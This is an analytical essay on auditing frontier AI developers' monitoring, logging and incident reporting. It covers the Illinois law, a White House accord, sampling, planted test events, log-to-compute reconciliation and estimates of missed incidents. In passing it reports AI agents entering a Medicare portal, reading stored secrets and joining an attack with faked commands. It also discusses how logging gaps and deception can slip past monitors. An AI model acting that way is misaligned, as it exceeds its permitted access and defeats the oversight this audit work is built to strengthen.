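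None of the four layers includes reporting incidents to the government, although the task force has begun to ask for it. At a meeting in October, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. It gave itself 120 days from 15 October, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

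### The law and the accord compared

| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The six signatories |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with Section 10, mainly the developer's own framework | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Incident reporting | Required, but probably outside the audit | Not included |
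| Standard for the audit | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | None named |
| Independence | No financial interest, and no fee that depends on the result | Required but not defined |
| When to hire the auditor | Every year from January 2028 | By 31 December 2026 |
| When the audit must finish | No date | No date |
| Who receives the findings | The public and the state, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
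| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None |

The accord gives the auditor a more useful task than the Illinois law does, but only the Illinois law gives outsiders a way to learn the result and punish a company that skips the audit. The reference to generally accepted standards is weak because no such standards yet exist for AI monitoring. The first auditors in Illinois will have to adapt standards from accounting and cybersecurity, and two firms may do this quite differently.

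### Why California and New York have no audit duty

California and New York regulate the same developers as Illinois in much the same way. The Illinois definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the two earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for outside audits in both California and New York, but neither final law requires them. Developers in those states must still publish a framework and follow it. The attorney general has to rely on whistleblowers, news reports and investigations to find out whether they do.

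### Arguments for and against

Supporters of the Illinois law want safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, put it in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Pritzker argued that the states had to act because Congress and the president would not. The Daily Herald reported that before signing the bill, he said many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. The best argument for the audit itself is that without it, Illinois would require companies to follow their frameworks but have no regular way of finding out whether they did.

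The most common objection is that different state laws create a patchwork that is costly to follow. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "patchwork" for the growing set of state rules. As an objection to the audit, this is weak for now, because only Illinois requires one and DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws otherwise very similar. It would become much stronger if ten states each wrote their own audit rules. Desai separately worries that smaller firms could not afford audits, but the revenue threshold in Illinois protects them.

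Another objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. The delay until 2028 partly addresses this because, as MultiState notes, it gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise the law will require. But the accord's signatories have set themselves a four-week deadline, so some will probably hire an accounting or cybersecurity firm with little experience of frontier models.

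The Trump administration prefers cooperation to regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The advantage of the voluntary approach is that, if the companies keep their promises, outside auditors will be at work a year before Illinois requires any. But a company that is hiding a problem has the strongest reason to delay its audit or narrow the scope, and the accord gives nobody the power to stop it.

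### If federal law overrides the states

The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord into law. Congress could then decide whether states may keep stricter rules. The Illinois Act already bars the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

Section 17 of the Act also lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. To qualify, the federal document must require incident reporting and outside audits that are at least as strict as those in Illinois, or substantially equivalent to them. The accord would not qualify, since it has no reporting rules. Michael's reporting system might meet the reporting condition if it came with written requirements, but the audit condition would still have to be met.

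A federal law that overrode the states would not have to meet any of these conditions. If Congress enacted the accord as it stands and barred states from going further, the public would lose the published audit reports, and Illinois could no longer fine a developer that skipped its audit. In return, every covered developer would have an auditor with a clear duty to examine monitoring and detection. Congress could keep the benefits of both by combining the accord's audit duties, expanded to cover incident reporting, with Illinois's publication rules and penalties.

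## How an auditor would test monitoring and reporting

AI monitoring has no accepted standard yet, but auditors can start from two proposals. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could audit itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders could audit a developer and how much access they would need.

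### Two proposals for auditing developers

An internal audit team reports to the company's board, not to the managers whose work it examines. According to Gomez and colleagues, such a team could examine a developer's models, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions. Those systems include monitoring, logging and incident response. They change more slowly than models, and auditors can examine them with methods they already know from cybersecurity, so an audit of monitoring should cost less than an audit of a model and stay valid for longer.

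For monitoring after release, Gomez and colleagues also suggest examining logs of attacks that the company detected and blocked, and checking that each incident led to a suitable response, such as a change to the model or its safeguards. Both tests cover only events the company has already noticed. In July 2026, they could have shown how OpenAI handled its alerts, but not that one of its agents had entered the Medicare portal in June.

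Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusion. They call their cost figures loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Access that bears on monitoring | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Overview of safeguards, written statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
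| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, past incidents, escalation records | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All systems and staff, with continuous automated checks | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, inspections at short notice | Deception by methods nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

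The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 1 is too low for an audit of monitoring, because the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what it does. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic came closer to level 2, but it was about the speed of research. Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and other groups that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. The levels are still useful because they show how little a lower-level audit can prove.

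### Existence, design and a year of operation

Suppose a company promises that its staff will review every flagged case within 24 hours. Auditors call a safeguard like this a control. An auditor can check that the control exists by reading the written rule and looking at the queue of cases.

To check the design, an auditor asks whether the rule would work if everyone followed it. If the screen flags 400 cases a day and three reviewers can each read 80, the rule will fail because the company can review only 240 cases a day.

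To find out whether the control worked all year, the auditor needs records from the whole year. Accountants already report on design and operation separately. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) describes two kinds of report on companies that provide services to others. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated, typically over six to 12 months. The Cloud Security Alliance elsewhere describes a typical operating test, in which the auditor picks a sample of former employees and confirms that the company removed their access.

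PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the board that oversees US company auditors, ranks the evidence an auditor can gather about a control. Asking staff about the control is the weakest evidence and never enough alone. Watching them work is better, reading the documents is better still, and performing the control again is usually best. To test the 24-hour rule this last way, an auditor would reread flagged cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, then compare those decisions with their own.

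Even a full year of good results covers only the systems the auditor tested. For eleven months, the contractor platforms had no filters. A Type 2 report on the filters in Anthropic's public products could still have been favourable for that whole period, unless the auditor had also checked which safeguards covered each access route.

### Turning a promise into a checkable statement

A promise to "monitor and report" is so vague that it is hard to violate, like the thin framework in the Illinois example. To be checkable, it must specify which cases it covers, what has to happen and by when, and where the evidence will be.

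*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, which publishes software security standards: "Verify that AI interactions are logged with session context and AI-specific telemetry." An auditor would still have to decide how much context is enough. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU AI Act's logging duty into a more specific checklist, which covers whether the logs hold full content or only metadata, who can read them, whether investigators can search them, and whether they show what any outside AI component contributed.

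For incidents, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they used, what they decided and what they still had to do. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for average detection time and decide in advance what will happen, such as an outside audit, if they miss them.

The table applies these ideas to six common promises. The numbers are examples, not recommendations.

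| Promise | Checkable statement | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We review alerts promptly" | Staff review every flagged case within 24 hours | Times of alerts and reviews | Check a random sample and reread some of the cases |
| "We detect misuse" | The screen catches at least 90% of agreed test events within an hour | List of planted events; alert records | Plant test events |
| "We log our models' activity" | The log covers all activity except listed exemptions | Logs; computing or billing records | Compare the totals |
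| "We keep our records" | Flagged sessions stay available and unaltered for two years | Storage settings; stored sessions | Ask for randomly chosen old sessions |
| "We report incidents" | The affected party hears within 72 hours of the first confirmed alert | Incident files; sent messages | Follow every serious incident from log to notice |
| "We fix what goes wrong" | Every serious incident has a dated fix, and someone has retested it | Repair records; test results | Repeat the retest |

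The company and the auditor also have to agree on what the terms mean. For the 24-hour rule, they must settle whether the 24 hours start when the screen raises the alert or when a person first opens it, and whether closing a case unread counts as a review.

An auditor can find unreported incidents by checking whether each incident in the log has a matching notice. The auditor can also compare each notice with the original record to find what the company left out. Cruise's first report met its deadline, so only a comparison with the video would have revealed that the report omitted the dragging.

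### Sampling flagged cases

Suppose a company flagged 40,000 cases last year. The auditor picks 299 at random and finds that staff reviewed all of them within 24 hours. If 1% of all reviews had been late, the chance of picking 299 on-time cases would have been

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of reviews were late.

The sample size depends on the failure rate the auditor wants to rule out. The total number of cases hardly matters if it is large. A sample of 59 cases with no failures is enough to rule out a failure rate of 5%, but ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. If one of the 299 reviews was late, the auditor can only say that the rate is below about 1.6%. To allow for one late review and still rule out 1%, the auditor should plan from the start to sample 473 cases.

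The calculation assumes that the list of flagged cases is complete, that the auditor chooses the sample at random, and that the recorded times are correct. If the company chooses the cases, the result means very little.

Even when these assumptions hold, a clean sample can miss serious failures. One per cent of 40,000 is 400, so the company could have been late almost 400 times. Suppose the cases were spread evenly over the year and nobody reviewed any on one day. The chance that a sample of 299 contains no case from that day is (364/365)²⁹⁹, or about 44%. The auditor should therefore check every severe case and sample only the rest. It would also help to plot all 40,000 review times by day, which a computer can do in seconds.

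Staff can review an alert promptly and still make a bad decision, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert on 27 June. To catch such errors, a second reviewer has to reread some of the sample and judge whether the response was right.

### Planting test events

A sample of flagged cases contains nothing that the screen missed. To measure misses, the auditor can plant harmless events that the screen should catch and count how many it does. If it catches 57 of 60, for example, its catch rate on the planted events is 95%.

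With so few events, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The usual margin-of-error formula, applied earlier to a small hospital's sepsis cases, gives a range of about 89% to 101% here, but a catch rate can't exceed 100%. An exact calculation avoids this problem and gives a range of about 86% to 99%. The lower limit is the catch rate at which 57 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 57 or fewer would be equally rare. For a company that had promised to catch at least 90%, the result would be promising but not yet proof, because the range extends below 90%.

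The auditor can learn more by following each planted event through the whole process. In this invented example, all 60 events are serious enough to require a notice.

| Stage | Events that reached it | Share of all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The screen raised an alert | 57 | 95% |
| Staff reviewed it within 24 hours | 54 | 90% |
| Staff passed it to someone who could act | 41 | 68% |
| That person drafted a correct notice in time | 38 | 63% |

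The screen works well, but more than a third of the events never lead to a notice. Most of these are lost when reviewers have to pass a case on, so a better classifier would help little. Training the reviewers or giving them a clearer rule would help more.

The test depends on planted events resembling real ones and on the staff handling them not knowing which are planted. Auditors will base many events on past incidents, so a rate of 95% may apply only to familiar problems. The overall rate can also be high when the screen works poorly in one part of the system. If five of the 60 events came through the telephone service and the screen missed three of those but no others, it caught 95% overall but only 40% of the telephone events.

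A few senior people should know about planted events in advance, and someone must stop each one before it reaches the police, a regulator or a customer. Planting too many would also take reviewers away from real cases.

### Comparing logs with computing records

Planted events test only the parts of the system the auditor knows about. To look for activity that nobody logged, the auditor can compare the whole monitoring log with the computing records that companies keep to manage costs. The figures below are invented and cover one month of a developer's internal use, measured in tokens.

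| Item | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Total in the computing records | 500 billion |
| Total in the monitoring log | 470 billion |
| Difference | 30 billion |
| Explained by repeated runs after crashes | 18 billion |
| Explained by approved hardware tests | 7 billion |
| Unexplained | 5 billion |

Although the unexplained part is only 1% of the total, it amounts to 5,000 runs if a typical agent run uses a million tokens. That is about seven times the number of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The company should have to find out what those runs were.

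For this to work, the two records must be independent. If one faulty setting removes the same runs from both, the totals will still match and the auditor won't notice the missing runs. The records also have to measure the same thing, which is difficult when teams count repeated or cancelled runs differently. Brundage and colleagues warn that tracking computing use accurately is technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take much of it on trust. A bill from an outside cloud provider is better evidence than the developer's spreadsheet.

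Monthly totals can match by accident because double counting in one place may cancel out a gap in another, so the auditor should compare the records by day and by computing cluster. Even then, matching totals show only that the log has entries for the activity, not that the entries are true. The runs with faked commands in the Hugging Face case would have used computing power like any others, so the totals could still have matched.

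Deployers can run a simpler version. The pharmacy chain from the first section could compare the number of exchanges on its developer's monthly invoice with the number in its own log.

### Estimating the incidents nobody found

The last test estimates how many incidents the company missed altogether, with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

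Suppose automated monitoring found 40 incidents in a year, user complaints revealed 30, and 12 were on both lists. Monitoring therefore found 12 of the 30 incidents that users reported, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, its 40 finds imply a total of

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct incidents, so neither source found the other 42 of the estimated 100. The estimate is rough, and a common approximation gives a range of about 65 to 130. Even at the low end, the company would have missed several incidents.

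The method assumes that the two sources work independently, that every incident is about equally easy to find, and that the auditor can tell when two records describe the same event. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI. If the monitoring team reads the complaints and then searches for those incidents, the overlap will be too large. An overlap of 20 instead of 12 lowers the estimate to 60 and makes the company look better than it is. If the auditor misses four of the real matches because the descriptions are vague, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 150.

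Both sources may be unable to detect some incidents. An agent that quietly enters another organisation's server might trigger no alert and affect no user. Even if there were 200 such incidents, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate would be 100. An auditor should therefore treat the result as a probable minimum and choose sources that collect different information, such as the developer's logs and the connection records of outside websites.

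Despite these problems, the estimate is worth making. A company that has found 58 incidents may think it has found nearly all of them, but a small overlap between its sources is a good reason to doubt that.

### No agreed standard, and systems that change every week

An auditor who measures a catch rate of 95% may not know whether that is good enough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written detailed criteria for frontier AI audits that everyone accepts. Companies' own policies don't supply them either. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only about half described a dedicated system for responding to incidents.

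Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that fixed standards can do harm because they go out of date quickly. They note that in less than a year, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and then added the ability to handle images. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the standards.

Their argument is stronger for tests of what a model can do than for tests of monitoring. An auditor can sensibly ask whether staff read an alert within 24 hours for any model, but the right time limit may change. A day might be acceptable for a suspicious chat but would be far too long for an alert like OpenAI's on 19 July, when agents were reading stored secrets within hours. A standards board could keep the tests and revise the limits. Until such a board exists, the auditor and the company should agree on the statements, sample sizes and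 pass marks before anyone looks at the data, and publish them with the result.

Yearly audits are a bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a company updates its software every week, and each update has a 1% chance of breaking part of the logging without anyone noticing. The chance of at least one break in a year is

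1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%.

An auditor can handle much of this by checking different things at different intervals. Lines of responsibility change slowly and need only a yearly review. A program can compare the logs with computing records every night, and a major new model or a serious incident can trigger an extra audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose a "live" certificate that lists the model version, safety settings and access routes it covers. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or carry a warning until someone had checked the change.

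Somebody has to audit the program that runs an automated audit, a problem Gomez and colleagues call a potential "infinite regress". The auditor can also use planted events to test this program, by switching off logging on a harmless test run and checking whether the nightly comparison detects it. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and methods of their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them, as industrial plants in Gujarat could.

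### Private conversations and unreliable logs

Flagged conversations can include medical questions, confessions and company secrets, and users did not agree to let an auditor read them. However, most of the tests don't require the auditor to read users' conversations. The 24-hour check needs only times, the comparison with computing records needs only totals, and planted events contain no real person's data.

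The auditor has to read some conversations to judge whether reviewers made the right decisions. A small team could read perhaps 50 of the 299 cases, with names removed, in what Gomez and colleagues call a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network and no way to export data. This reduces the intrusion but doesn't eliminate it, since researchers have sometimes identified people from data with the names removed. Where a developer keeps no logs for a business customer, the auditor should report that customer's use as untested.

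Missing logs are a problem even when nobody intended to hide anything. In an example audit finding, Gomez and colleagues describe a company whose normal deletion schedule had removed key data before anyone investigated an incident. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. Ninety days may be enough for the company's own investigators, but an auditor who arrived in December would find no flagged sessions from before September. It would be better to keep flagged sessions until the yearly audit is finished, or to let the auditor draw part of the sample every month.

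*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) simulated an organisation trying to explain failures while using someone else's model. It explained none without logs of inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs, and 79% with complete logs. The figures are synthetic, so the exact percentages mean little, but even complete logs did not explain every failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also recording the tools an agent used and the plans it rejected, and protecting the logs against tampering.

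Before the test begins, the auditor needs a rule for missing records. Suppose 12 of the 299 sampled cases have no review record and the other 287 are fine. If the auditor leaves out the 12, the failure rate is zero. If the auditor counts them as failures, it is 4%. Counting them is better, because otherwise a company could improve its result by losing files. Refused access should also count against a company. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw a negative conclusion if the company has no good reason for refusing. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor whose work the company restricts must either withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

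### False comfort and cost

A clean audit can make people less careful. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had listed its risks and written procedures for handling incidents, but it had not repaired known weaknesses, and intruders used them. Gomez and colleagues cite this as a case where oversight looked sound in documents while the technical controls failed. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that people systematically failed to follow the documented procedures.

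Testing how monitoring worked in practice, as well as checking documents, would have helped in both cases, but no audit can guarantee that a system is safe. US federal managers base their controls on *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO, the government's audit office, warns there that even well-run controls provide "reasonable, not absolute, assurance", because people make mistakes, managers override rules and employees can conspire.

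A narrow conclusion makes readers less likely to overestimate what an audit showed. Instead of writing that "the company's monitoring is effective," the auditor could state that they checked 299 flagged cases from the public chat product between January and December, found no late reviews, and did not test internal agents. The auditor should also report a broken control that has not yet caused any known harm. Under PCAOB's standard, how severe a weakness is depends on what could reasonably go wrong, not on whether it already has. By that reasoning, Anthropic's missing filters were a serious weakness even though staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read.

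Selective publication is another source of false comfort, as in New York. A company with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean sample of 299. If it paid for five separate audits and published only the best, the chance of having a clean one to show would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

A public register of audits, with an entry made before each one starts, would reveal the other four.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, for whom a $1 million level 2 audit would be a minor expense. But Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so a developer that considered only the direct cost would save nothing by complying. The staff who answer an auditor's questions often also run the monitoring, and too many audits would take them away from it.

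Smaller companies can start with the tests that take the least work. Checking 299 cases at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours. Comparing two sets of totals takes almost no time once someone has written the program. Estimating unseen incidents requires only two existing lists and someone to match their entries. Planted events take more work because someone has to design them and supervise each one, but several small deployers that use the same system could share a set.
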